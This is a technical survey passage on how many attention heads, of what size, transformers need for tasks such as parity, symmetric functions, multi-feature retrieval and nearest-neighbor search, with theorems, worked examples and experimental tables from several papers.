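The alternating-sum argument requires only that each token depend on at most one bit, so it applies to any task that contains a parity problem in this form. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the Endpoint Selection Problem to k selector bits, whose parity determines the endpoint, and show that this version needs exactly k + 1 heads.

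They also prove that induction with m hops requires at least m heads in a single attention-only layer. To do so, they encode the bits in a sequence so that following the hops computes their parity. For three bits, the sequence has one block per bit, followed by a final "?":

| Bit | Block if the bit is 0 | Block if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | a 0 b 1 | a 1 b 0 |
| Second | 0 a 1 b | 0 b 1 a |
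| Third | ? 0 | ? 1 |

The bits 1, 0, 1 become "a 1 b 0 0 a 1 b ? 1 ?". If every hop uses the latest earlier occurrence of a token, the hops from the final "?" lead to 1, then b, then 0, which is the parity of the three bits. A layer that could perform three hops with two heads could therefore compute three-bit parity with two heads, which is impossible. The number of heads needed may be much higher than m, because in the known one-layer solutions it grows exponentially with the number of hops.

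### Threshold degree and symmetric functions

Clearing the denominators turns a model with k heads into a polynomial of degree at most k whose sign gives the answer. A function's threshold degree is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign computes the function. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that head complexity is never lower than threshold degree. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that parity on n bits has threshold degree n, which again shows that parity needs at least n heads.

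A symmetric function's output depends only on the number of ones in its input. Viswanathan and colleagues find that its head complexity is exactly the number of times the output changes as the number of ones rises from 0 to n. The table applies this rule to functions of ten bits.

| Function of ten bits | Changes in the answer | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More than five bits are 1 | 1 | 1 |
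| Exactly five bits are 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All bits are equal | 2 | 2 |
| The number of ones is divisible by 3 | 7 | 7 |
| The number of ones is odd | 10 | 10 |

The proof that fewer heads fail starts with any polynomial whose sign gives the answer. Averaging it over all orderings of the bits gives a polynomial that depends only on the number of ones and has no higher degree. This polynomial must cross zero wherever the answer changes as the number of ones increases, so its degree is at least the number of changes. The proof that the stated number of heads is enough uses the same construction as for parity, with one root at each change. Position vectors do not reduce the number of heads needed, even though they let the model distinguish inputs with the same number of ones.

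These counts assume that the model must be right on every input. By the rule for symmetric functions, allowing a few errors can reduce the number of heads needed. Flipping the answer of ten-bit parity on the all-zeros input removes one change, so nine heads can be right on 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs. Six heads can be right on 1,004, or 98%, by answering "even" whenever there are at most two or at least eight ones, which is wrong only on the 20 inputs with exactly one or nine ones. On short strings, a trained model with fewer heads than the theorem requires could therefore look as if it had learned parity.

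### A function that needs more heads than its threshold degree

Threshold degree does not always equal head complexity. Viswanathan and colleagues give an example with ten bits in two blocks of five. Write $s_i = 1$ if bit i of the first block is 0 and $s_i = -1$ if it is 1, and define $t_i$ in the same way for the second block. The function is 1 when

$$\left(\sum_i s_i\right)\left(\sum_j t_j\right) - 3\sum_i s_i t_i > 0$$

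The left side has degree 2 and is never zero, so the threshold degree is at most 2. It cannot be 1, because fixing eight of the bits in a certain way leaves XOR on the other two. Although the threshold degree is 2, two heads are not enough to compute the function.

With two heads, the polynomial F is a sum of two products of affine expressions, since $N_1D_2 + N_2D_1 + tD_1D_2 = (N_1 + tD_1)D_2 + N_2D_1$. The coefficients of the terms that combine one bit from each block form a 5 × 5 matrix. Each product contributes a matrix of rank at most 2, so their sum has rank at most 4.

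The function requires rank 5. If the only 1 in the second block is at position j, the left side of the inequality simplifies to $6s_j$. The second block then selects one bit of the first block, and the function returns the opposite of that bit. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that handling all five selections and the inputs obtained by flipping an entire block correctly requires five independent columns, so the function needs at least three heads. A quadratic polynomial can combine the two blocks in more ways than two heads can.

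The researchers specified the model and the question, and GPT-5.6 Sol then derived the threshold-degree bound and the count for symmetric functions in about nine and a half hours, without web search or human help after the initial prompt. The researchers later asked for a function on which the two measures differ, and GPT-5.6 Sol found a 128-bit example and then the ten-bit one. Lean checked the proofs but could not check whether each formal statement expressed the intended claim, so a human expert compared the statements with the claims in the paper.

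### Bounds for arbitrary functions

With enough heads, one layer can compute any Boolean function. Every such function is a sum of products of bits with integer coefficients. XOR, for example, is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. Rajaraman and colleagues use one head for each product. The head puts nearly all of its attention on the query token if every bit in the product is 1, and on the bits that are 0 otherwise. The weight on the query token therefore approximates the product. The readout multiplies these weights by the coefficients and adds them up.

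There are $2^n$ possible products, so $2^n$ heads are enough. The method can use more heads than necessary, such as three for XOR, which needs only two. Viswanathan and colleagues give a better bound for functions that depend only on a weighted sum of the bits with positive weights. If the sum can take M different values, M − 1 heads are enough. With four bits and the weights 1, 1, 2 and 2, the sum takes seven values, so six heads are enough for any function of it.

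Rajaraman and colleagues prove by counting that almost all Boolean functions of n bits need on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads or more. After the readout, the behavior of a model with k heads depends on at most 4kn + 2k + 1 numbers, whatever its width. For each input, the answer is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most k + 1 in these numbers. A 1968 theorem by Warren limits how many combinations of signs such polynomials can produce, so k heads can compute at most about $2^{Ckn^2}$ different functions, for some constant C. There are $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions of n bits, so models with far fewer than $2^n/n^2$ heads can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

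For 20 bits, $2^n$ is about a million and $2^n/n^2$ is about 2,600, although the second figure leaves out an unknown constant. By either figure, a single attention-only layer of practical size can compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. The counting argument does not show which functions are hard, and finding a specific natural function that needs exponentially many heads remains an open problem. Parity needs only $n$ heads, so it is not an example.

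### Stronger readouts

The exact counts depend on the linear readout. Three other papers study parity with something more powerful after attention.

| Work | What follows attention | Query | Result for parity on n bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues; Viswanathan and colleagues | Linear readout | Fixed | Exactly n heads |
| Hsu and Xu | Polynomial of degree D | Fixed | Heads × D must be at least n, and that is enough |
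| Hsu | Ratio of two polynomials of degree at most p | Depends on the last bit | Heads × p must be at least n/4 |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | Feed-forward network of fixed size | Depends on the last bit | Any fixed number of heads fails on long inputs |

In Hsu and Xu's model, the readout can multiply coordinates of the attention output together. With a polynomial readout of degree D, k heads compute the sign of a polynomial of degree at most kD in the input bits. Parity on 12 bits therefore takes 12 heads with a linear readout, four with a cubic one and one with a readout of degree 12. The same trade-off holds for every symmetric function, with its threshold degree in place of the number of bits. Longer value vectors do not reduce the number of heads needed. Hsu and Xu leave out position vectors, but with a linear readout their result for symmetric functions agrees with that of Viswanathan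 and colleagues, who include them.

Hsu allows a ratio of polynomials and reads from the last input bit, which permits products of two bits within each head. Each of these two changes halves the bound. With p = 1, the bound is n/4 heads, which is consistent with one head being able to compute XOR when it reads from the last bit. Hsu also shows that near misses like the six-head model above disappear as the strings get longer. If the number of heads and the degree stay fixed, agreement with parity on random inputs falls to chance.

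Kozachinskiy and colleagues include the feed-forward network of a standard layer. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a random input that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity on n bits, it is n. For majority, it grows only like the square root of n and is about 8 on 101 bits. They show that for a one-layer transformer of fixed size, the answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the input bits, whose degrees do not grow with n. A known theorem then limits the transformer's average sensitivity to the square root of n, up to logarithmic factors. This rules out parity on long strings but does not give the number of heads needed for a particular length.

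Hsu's paper also covers feed-forward networks that grow with the input, in a part that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 derived. Suppose the network has a fixed number of layers, ℓ, with at most m units in each, and the gap between its scores for odd and even inputs does not shrink too quickly as n grows. With suitable limits on the size of the weights, the number of heads times $m^\ell$ must grow almost in proportion to n. A single head can satisfy this bound if the network is large enough, and Hsu notes that one head followed by a growing network can compute parity.

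## One head followed by a feed-forward network

A large enough feed-forward network removes the limits that apply to a single head with a linear readout. With such networks, a transformer with one head is a universal approximator, meaning that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and every error ε > 0, some choice of size and weights brings the model within ε of the function. This property does not establish how large the model must be or whether training would find the weights.

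Mathematicians proved universal approximation for feed-forward networks around 1989. Transformers need a separate proof because the right output at one position can depend on the inputs at other positions. To label "duck" as a noun or a verb, the feed-forward network needs a vector at "duck" that already reflects the rest of the sentence, which only attention can supply.

### A distinct code for every context

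The first proof that transformers are universal approximators, from 2019, used a very large number of attention layers. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, needed only one attention layer with one head. Their head gives each token a code that changes whenever the token or the set of tokens in the sequence changes.

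The head's query, key and value matrices have rank 1, so the head can be as small as size 1. Keys and values use the same projection, which makes each token's value proportional to its score. If $a_j$ is the score of token j from a given position, the head's output there is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j e^{a_j}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose the tokens A, B and C have scores of 6, 3 and 0 from the position of token A. The table compares this average with hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score.

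| Tokens in the sequence | Softmax | Hardmax |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5.858 | 6 |
| A, C | 5.985 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 5.844 | 6 |

The softmax output identifies the sequence, and the residual connection adds the token's own vector, so the sum identifies both the token and its context. Hardmax loses the context because it discards the small weights on lower-scoring tokens, which carry that information. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that one layer of hardmax attention cannot produce codes that identify both, however many heads it has.

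The feed-forward network then works as a lookup table from codes to answers. The construction uses 4(s + d) parameters in the head and d(2TN + d) in the network to memorize labels for every token in N sequences of length T, where s is the head size and d is the model width. With s = 1, d = 64 and 1,000 sequences of ten tokens, the head has 260 parameters and the network about 1.28 million. The basic version requires that no token occur twice in a sequence, but trainable position vectors remove that condition.

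Universal approximation takes one more step, because continuous inputs have infinitely many values. A feed-forward network before the head rounds the inputs to a grid. The head gives each grid sequence its code, and the network after the head returns the function's value there. A finer grid reduces the error, which the theorem measures as an average over the domain. Without position vectors, the result covers only functions for which shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (2026) uses the same combination of codes and lookup to study regression, but builds the codes with a stack of layers that grows with the sequence length.

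### Attention as the lookup table

Two papers from 2025 move the lookup into attention itself. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, prove that one head is universal without any feed-forward network if a suitable linear layer comes before it. They divide the input domain into a grid and create one slot for each grid point v. For an input z, written as one long vector, the slot has the score

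$$R\left(v \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v \rVert^2\right)$$

where R is a large constant. The grid point closest to z has the highest score, so the softmax puts nearly all the weight on its slot. The value in that slot is the function's value at v.

For XOR, the slots are 00, 01, 10 and 11. With R = 20 and the input 10, their scores are 0, −10, 10 and 0, so slot 10 receives more than 99.9% of the weight and the head outputs almost exactly 1. The earlier impossibility proof for XOR does not apply here because the linear layer combines both bits before attention. A standard transformer has no such layer before its first attention layer.

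The number of slots grows exponentially with the size of the input. For example, an input of ten tokens with four coordinates each, and ten grid points per coordinate, requires 10<sup>40</sup> slots. Liu and colleagues show that far fewer slots are enough if the inputs fall into a limited number of small clusters.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, use the softmax to select from evenly spaced output values instead. After a linear layer, one head can approximate a different clipped linear function for each token, where clipping keeps the function's output between two limits, a and b. With p values between these limits, the spacing contributes an error of at most (b − a)/p. H heads divide this bound by H, so extra heads improve precision here. For universal approximation, the paper uses two layers of multi-head attention, or one layer followed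 by an additional softmax.

### The cost of close codes

Kajitsuka and Sato's theorem guarantees only a tiny gap between codes. For a vocabulary of ten tokens, sequences of length 5, a model width of 10, and token vectors whose lengths and distances are about 1, the guaranteed minimum gap is less than 10<sup>−310,000</sup>. Distinguishing codes that close would take about a million bits per number. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual gaps may be much larger. But in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) note that the earlier memorization results for single-layer transformers either assume infinite precision or ignore the number of bits. They also conclude that attention identifies sequences efficiently, while the feed-forward network is the bottleneck when every token needs a label.

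A small experiment in the 2023 paper suggests that trained models can make some use of heads this narrow. Kajitsuka and Sato trained transformers with heads of size 1 to label names in the CoNLL-2003 dataset. A one-layer model reached 98.7% accuracy on the training data after 800 passes through it, though models with three or six layers learned faster. The experiment did not measure accuracy on new text, and many words in such a dataset have the same label in every context.

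Even with exact numbers, a small network cannot always use what the head encodes. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* gives one task where it can and two where it cannot. The first is recognizing palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. The head can take each bit in the first half of the string, subtract its mirror image, and add up the differences with weights 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. For 1011, the sum is (1 − 1) + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = −0.1. The sum is zero only for a palindrome, so a network of fixed size can check it. The number of bits of precision the head needs grows in proportion to the length of the string.

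Function composition is harder. The input is a list of T numbers that defines a function φ, and the model must decide whether φ(φ(1)) = 1. The first entry determines which other entry to check, so the head's output must preserve the answer for every possible first entry. The other T − 1 entries affect that output only through their weighted sum, which has d coordinates, and their total weight. With exact arithmetic, these values could encode all the entries, but a small network could not decode them. The paper proves that either the model width or the size of the network must grow as a power of T. The same holds for deciding whether two numbers in a list sum to zero.

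### Retrieving several features

*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) relates this requirement to the number of heads. In its simplest example, the model must read T numbers between 0 and 1 and return the maximum plus the minimum. This is a 2-retrieval task because the model must retrieve two features of the sequence and combine them.

In general, a D-retrieval task computes D features and applies a smooth function $F_0$ to them:

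$$z_i = \min_{t \in S_i} f_i(x(t)), \qquad \text{target} = F_0(z_1, \dots, z_D)$$

Here x(t) is the token at position t, and $S_i$ contains at least a quarter of the positions. A maximum also fits this form, because the maximum of x is 1 minus the minimum of 1 − x. The lower bound also requires each $f_i$ to have a single lowest point with upward curvature, these points to differ, and every feature to affect the target. With enough features, D-retrieval tasks can approximate any continuous function from a sequence to a number.

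The theorem concerns a single attention layer with one feed-forward network before it and another after it. The model produces its output at an extra token with a fixed query. Let m be the number of coordinates per input token and γ the rate at which feed-forward networks approximate the functions $f_i$ and $F_0$.

| Heads | Head size | Parameters for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | On the order of $1/\varepsilon^{\gamma}$ are enough |
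| h, fewer than D | s | At least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{k}$ |
| 1 | At least T × m | On the order of $1/\varepsilon^{1+\gamma}$ are enough |

With D heads, each head can retrieve one feature. To compute the maximum plus the minimum, one head can use 20x as its score and the other −20x. On the inputs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the heads output 0.8999 and 0.2007, which sum to 1.1006, while the correct answer is 1.1. A multiplier larger than 20 brings the sum closer. The constant in front of $1/\varepsilon^{\gamma}$ can depend on T, but the exponent does not.

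A single very wide head can instead store the whole sequence. The network before attention puts each token in its own block of coordinates, turning the same inputs into (0.2, 0, 0), (0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). Equal attention averages them to (0.067, 0.3, 0.167), which keeps every number, divided by three. A five-layer network can then find the maximum and minimum. This is impractical for long sequences because of the width it requires.

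Between these cases, with fewer than D heads of limited size, the exponent is

$$k = \frac{T/4 - h - D + 1}{(s+1)h + 1} - 1$$

For one head of size 8 and D = 4, this gives (32 − 4)/10 − 1 = 1.8 at T = 128 and (256 − 4)/10 − 1 = 24.2 at T = 1,024. Halving the error then multiplies the lower bound by about 3.5 at the shorter length and by about 19 million at the longer one. For a fixed T, the cost is a power of 1/ε, but the exponent rises linearly with T. A wider head lowers it:

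| Size of the single head | k at T = 128 | k at T = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8 | 24.2 |
| 32 | No bound | 6.4 |
| 64 | No bound | 2.8 |
| 512 | No bound | No bound |

"No bound" means k is negative, so the theorem does not rule out a small model. For a head of size 512, k becomes positive only when T exceeds 2,072. The theorem is therefore informative mainly for narrow heads and long sequences.

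### Why too few heads are expensive

The proof counts how many sequences the heads can distinguish. Each head gives the most weight to one token at one position. With fewer heads than features, at least one feature has its lowest point in a region that contains none of these tokens. Every sequence in the proof includes the heavily weighted tokens, which limits how much the other tokens can change the softmax. At $T_0 = T/4 - h - D + 1$ other positions, each token can take about 1/ε values in that region, which gives about $(1/\varepsilon)^{T_0}$ sequences.

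Each head outputs only s numbers, and the proof also tracks its total softmax weight, which makes (s + 1)h numbers across all heads. At a precision of about $\varepsilon^{k+1}$, these numbers have about $(1/\varepsilon)^{(k+1)(s+1)h}$ distinguishable combinations. The formula for k makes the number of combinations smaller than the number of sequences, so by the pigeonhole principle two different sequences must share a combination. Their attention outputs then differ by at most about $\varepsilon^{k+1}$, but Yu and colleagues choose the token values so that the correct answers differ by at least 3ε.

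The feed-forward network must therefore magnify a difference by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^k$. The theorem assumes every weight has magnitude at most 1, so each hidden neuron can magnify the difference only by a fixed amount, and the network needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^k$ neurons. Without this limit, a network with extremely large weights could do the same with far fewer neurons. The bound is for a two-layer network, and allowing up to five layers reduces the exponent from $k$ to $k/4$.

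### Experiments

Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on a synthetic task with D = 4. The correct answer is the sum of four maxima, each taken along a different direction in the input space. They trained one-layer models with one to five heads on sequences of 8 to 128 tokens. In the main runs, every head had size 8, so total width grew with the number of heads. In control runs, they kept total width near 32. The table shows the validation error at T = 128, divided by the variance of the correct answers.

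| Heads | Total width, main runs | Error | Total width, control | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.145 | 32 | 0.0303 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.0147 | 32 | 0.0102 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.00158 | 33 | 0.000477 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.0000052 | 32 | 0.00000057 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.0000040 | 35 | 0.00000027 |

The main figures are averages over several runs, while the control has one figure per setting, so the two error columns are not directly comparable. In both, the error drops sharply between three heads and four, by a factor of about 300 in the main runs and more than 800 in the control, so additional width cannot explain the drop. With one to three heads, the error was also higher at 128 tokens than at 8. On a similar task with D = 3, the sharp drop came at three heads instead of four.

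The lower bound does not explain most of this pattern, though. For one to three heads, k is positive in only three of the 15 combinations of head count and length in the main runs, and in none of the control settings. The construction with D heads explains the break better. Once there are four heads, each can retrieve one maximum, and training can probably find that solution more easily.

The tests on real data used deeper models, for which Yu and colleagues conjecture that depth times head count must reach D. On MS MARCO, a text retrieval dataset, a two-layer model had to pick the correct passage for a query from 8 to 64 candidates. With 64 candidates, training accuracy rose from 15% with one head to 93% with eight and 99% with 12. Near 12 heads, the number of candidates barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the researchers lengthened the input by padding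 the images. A four-layer model showed a similar change near ten heads, where training accuracy was about 97% or higher at every length.

These results are weaker evidence about head count. Nobody knows D for either dataset, and Yu and colleagues infer it from the break itself. Head size was fixed, so adding heads also increased total width, from 32 to 512 on MS MARCO and from 16 to 384 on CIFAR-10, and there was no control like the one for the synthetic task. The curves for different lengths also had to converge as training accuracy approached 100%.

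Validation accuracy did not show the same break. With 64 candidates on MS MARCO, it peaked at 13.7% with two heads and fell to 8.8% with 16. For the longest CIFAR-10 inputs, it rose from 40% with one head to 56% with eight, then fell to 48% with 24. Heads and width added beyond those peaks helped the models fit their training data but not generalize.

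## One wide head against many narrow heads

In the tests by Yu and colleagues on real data, each extra head also made the layer larger. Under the usual convention, each extra head makes the others narrower. Adding heads this way is worthwhile for endpoint selection on graphs with cycles, which Tesfaye and colleagues solve with two narrow heads but not with one head of any width. It is not worthwhile for other tasks.

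### The low-rank bottleneck

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can distinguish. A head's scoring matrix, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, has rank at most s, the head size. At a model width of 512, a head of size 16 therefore ignores 496 of the 512 independent directions in which two tokens can differ as keys.

Each of 32 such heads applies the softmax to its own scores, and the layer adds up the outputs only afterwards. The heads' scoring matrices can add up to a matrix of rank 512, but this does not undo the loss, because no head uses the combined score.

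Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, prove that a head of size n or more can produce any table of positive attention weights for a sequence of n tokens with linearly independent vectors. The independence lets the head give every pair of tokens any score, so it can use the logarithms of the desired weights, suitably scaled. A smaller head cannot always do this. Suppose the width and head size are both 1 and the two token vectors are 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever the head has learned, so that token must attend equally to both tokens.

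Their second theorem compares two layers with h heads each. Heads in the first layer have the usual size d/h, while heads in the second have a larger fixed size that does not shrink as h grows. The second layer can compute everything the first can, and some functions the first cannot. It has more parameters, but in the function that proves the point, all the heads share one scoring matrix, which makes them equivalent to a single head. When the fixed size is the full width d, that function is an ordinary full-width head. The theorem therefore implies that two or more heads of the usual size cannot exactly reproduce a full-width head whose matrices have full rank, even though the parameter counts are equal. Two narrow heads can also do things that one wide head cannot, so neither arrangement is strictly more expressive.

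Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw signs of the bottleneck in BERT large, a 24-layer language model. The table compares its F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, with that of a model half as wide with a fixed head size of 128.

| Heads | Width 1,024, usual split: head size | Parameters | F1 | Width 512, head size 128: parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 336M | 90.89 | 168M | 89.60 |
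| 16 | 64 | 336M | 90.61 | 218M | 90.43 |
| 32 | 32 | 336M | 90.45 | 319M | 90.95 |

Under the usual split, more than eight heads made the model slightly worse. Most of its pre-training used sequences of 128 tokens, so eight is also the largest number of heads possible without making the head size smaller than the sequence length. With a fixed head size, more heads helped but nearly doubled the number of parameters. The differences are small and do not justify using only one head. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that using fewer, larger heads did not by itself improve performance, and they conclude that the number of heads and the head size must both be large enough.

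### Finding the nearest vector

Neither theorem shows how many narrow heads it takes to approximate one wide head. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) answers this for a simple task. The input is a query point y and N target points, all unit vectors in d dimensions, and the layer must return the target closest to y. Semantic search similarly retrieves the database entry whose vector best matches a query.

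For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, x \cdot y$$

so the closest target is the one with the largest dot product. A full-width head can compute this by using a large multiple of the identity matrix as its scoring matrix and copying the target vectors to its output unchanged. If two targets have dot products of 0.8 and 0.6 with the query, a multiple of 10 gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and a multiple of 100 puts practically all the weight on the closer one. The same construction works for any number of targets.

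A head narrower than d can't represent the identity matrix, which has rank d, so it has to discard some directions. For example, a head of size 1 in two dimensions might compare only the first coordinates. For the query (0.6, 0.8), it gives the exact match (0.6, 0.8) a score of 0.36 and the perpendicular target (0.8, −0.6) a higher score of 0.48.

Amsel and colleagues prove that adding more such heads is a very inefficient remedy. Their theorem covers one attention layer and two random targets at right angles to each other. The error is the average squared distance between the output and the correct target, so always returning the midpoint of the two targets gives an error of 0.5. The theorem has two parts, in which C, C′, c and c′ are fixed constants.

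The first part is about high accuracy. If s ≤ d − 3 and ε ≤ c/(d + 1), the error is at least ε whenever the number of heads satisfies

$$h \le C \cdot 2^{\,d - (s+1)\log_2 (2d/s)}$$

At d = 64, the exponent is 50 for heads of size 1, 28 for size 8, and 13 for size 16. For half-width heads, the exponent is −2 at every d, so this bound does not rule them out.

The second part allows larger errors in high dimensions. If d ≥ 5 and ε ≥ c′/(d − 2e²s), the error is at least ε whenever

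$$h \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2e} \cdot \frac{d}{s + C'/\varepsilon}\right)^{C'/\varepsilon}$$

For a fixed error, the required number of heads grows as a power of d/s, and the exponent rises as the permitted error falls. The bound is informative only when the head size is less than about 18% of the model width, because otherwise the expression in parentheses is below 1. For heads of size 1, a corresponding construction from random heads also needs a number of heads that grows as a power of d, but with a higher exponent.

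A third theorem covers wider heads, but for a more complicated target that combines $2d^2 + 1$ nearest-neighbor functions with different offsets. About $2d^2$ full-width heads can approximate this target as closely as desired if the architecture allows a bias term inside the softmax. With heads of any size $s$ below $d$, the error stays above 1/40 unless the number of heads or the size of their output weights is exponential in $d - s$.

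### Why symmetry makes the task hard

With two targets, which one is the answer depends only on the sign of y · (x₁ − x₂). Rotating all the points together rotates the answer with them, so no direction in space is special. But a narrow head uses only the targets' components along the few directions in its keys.

To turn this into a count, Amsel and colleagues use spherical harmonics, which are to functions on a sphere what sines and cosines are to functions on a circle. Each has a degree, which corresponds to a frequency. Because of the symmetry, the nearest-neighbor function is spread evenly over all harmonics of the same degree. It has no even-degree harmonics, because reversing the query reverses the answer. A head of size s can match at most $\binom{s+\ell}{\ell}$ independent harmonics of degree ℓ. The table gives this limit for d = 64 and heads of size 8.

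| Degree | Harmonics in 64 dimensions | Most that one head can match | Heads needed to match them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 9 | At least 8 |
| 3 | 45,696 | 165 | At least 277 |
| 5 | 10,378,368 | 1,287 | At least 8,064 |

The function's share at each degree shrinks only slowly as the degree rises. A small error therefore requires matching high degrees, which takes an enormous number of heads.

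The proof holds for any rule that turns a head's compressed keys and the full query into weights, and for any d × d value matrix. Compressing the keys is therefore enough to cause the problem, and adding position vectors to the tokens or using a more elaborate scoring function does not fix it.

### Experiments on the nearest-neighbor task

Amsel and colleagues also trained standard transformers with feed-forward networks and normalization, at width 64 with 16 random points. Each point served as both query and target, so the nearest point would have been the query itself, and the task was to find the farthest point instead. Most of the reported results are the best of five runs.

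With one layer, only full-width heads learned the task accurately. Two heads of size 32 did much worse than one head of size 64, although both layers have 16,384 attention parameters. Even 128 heads of size 32, with 64 times as many parameters, failed. The proof for two targets did not settle the case of half-width heads, which this experiment tests. The experiment also shows that training can find the wide-head solution, since the learned scoring matrix was almost exactly a negative multiple of the identity, as the farthest-point version requires.

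Adding layers narrowed the gap but did not close it. The best model with narrower heads had five layers of 128 heads, each of size 32, and was no better than the one-layer model with a single full-width head. These settings imply that it had 320 times as many attention parameters, although the paper gives the ratio as 80. The comparison leaves out five-layer models with the standard parameter count, which were hard to train. In two-layer models, narrow heads also became less accurate as the number of points grew, while full-width heads stayed accurate.

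The same pattern appears in a task that researchers did not design to favor wide heads. In a 2022 experiment by Garg and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer receives examples of an unknown linear function in 20 dimensions and predicts its value at a new point. Amsel and colleagues reran the original code with 40 examples and a model width of 48. With the same number of parameters, models with one or two heads had clearly lower errors than models with eight or 16. The successful models had heads of size 48 or 24, more than the 20 input dimensions, while the others had heads of size 6 or 3. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) likewise finds that multi-head attention fails at this kind of regression unless the head size is close to the input dimension. It proposes scoring matrices that have full rank but require less computation than ordinary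 ones.

### Voting with a second layer

Narrow heads can avoid the bound with more depth, at least when there are only two targets. Suppose a head of size 1 compares the points along a random direction and puts all its weight on the higher-scoring target. It picks the correct target slightly more than half the time, with an advantage on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. At d = 64, it is right about 53% of the time. With enough independent heads, a majority vote is almost always right.

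An ordinary layer cannot easily count the votes. If 532 heads choose x₁ and 468 choose x₂, their sum is 532x₁ + 468x₂, and the next layer does not know what x₁ and x₂ were. Amsel and colleagues therefore give each vector two extra coordinates, one for a label and one as a scratchpad. The slides for a talk on the paper, *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, lay out the steps:

1. The label is 1 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and 0 for the query, and every scratchpad starts at 0.
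2. In the first layer, each head copies the label of its chosen target into the query's scratchpad. In the example, the total is 532 − 468 = 64.
3. In the second layer, the score of a target is its label times this total. The positive total selects x₁, and the layer copies its vector.

The score in the last step is a product of two numbers, so a head of size 1 can compute it. The theorem uses on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ heads, which is polynomial but far more than the one head needed at full width. In practice, when Amsel and colleagues added six extra learned coordinates to each point, narrow heads improved somewhat but still did much worse than full-width heads, even with three layers.

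With N targets, the model has to keep a count for each candidate, which seems to require a larger model as N grows. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with heads narrower than d can approximate the nearest-neighbor function for every N, however many layers it has. A counterexample would mean that depth can make up for low rank. The declining accuracy of the two-layer models fits the conjecture, but the question is open.

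### Storing many separate relations

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies a task in which narrow heads have the advantage. The task has m items, each with a fixed vector of length d, and R relations, each pointing from one item to another. Given any selection of the items, the layer must identify which of them are related. In the main model, each head scores every pair, and a pair counts as related if its highest score from any head exceeds a threshold. The model has no value vectors, since it only has to identify where to attend. Its size is measured by the total key budget K, the number of heads times the size of each head.

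A counting argument gives a minimum. The query and key matrices contain 2dK numbers in total. If each has b bits, they can encode at most about $2^{2bdK}$ different lists of relations, and every possible list needs its own setting. It follows that

$$K \ge \text{constant} \cdot \frac{R}{d} \log \frac{m^2}{R}$$

Most of the paper concerns lists in which each item points to exactly one other, so R = m and the minimum is on the order of (m/d) log m. No item in these lists has to attend to two places at once, so the usual reason for having several heads does not apply.

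Adler's construction assigns each item a random signature, a string of s entries, each 1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of the item it points to. A correct pair then scores s, while a wrong pair usually scores only about $\sqrt{s}$. One small head is enough if every item has its own coordinate in the token vectors.

When there are more items than dimensions, their vectors overlap, and each query and key picks up traces of other signatures. If a head is responsible for B targets, the main part of this noise is roughly

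$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{s \log m}$$

To keep it well below the correct score s, the head size must be at least on the order of $(B/d)^2 \log m$. Halving the number of targets per head therefore cuts the required head size to a quarter and the total budget to half. The table shows this for 2,048 items and a width of 512, leaving out constant factors.

| Heads | Targets per head | Size of each head | Total key budget |
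|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 16 log m | 16 log m |
| 2 | 1,024 | 4 log m | 8 log m |
| 4 | 512 | log m | 4 log m |
| 8 | 256 | log m | 8 log m |

Splitting into more than m/d heads brings no further benefit, because each head must have size about log m to distinguish the signatures. With m/d heads, the budget is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum.

The threshold on the highest score keeps noise from the other heads out of the decision. If the layer added the heads' scores instead, several heads would be equivalent to one wide head. Adler proves a similar but smaller advantage when each head applies a softmax, in which case $m/d$ heads need a total budget on the order of $(m/d)(\log m)^2$.

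As Adler points out, the single-head figures hold only for this construction, so a cleverer design might need less. The figures also cannot hold once they exceed the model width d, because a head of size d can already produce every scoring matrix that a larger head can.

In experiments with 64 to 512 items (m) and widths (d) of 16 to 64, the smallest successful budget was close to 1.19 × (m log m)/d. The best models had small heads, with a median size of 11, and the best number of heads rose with m/d. A single head often failed to reach the required accuracy at any budget tested.

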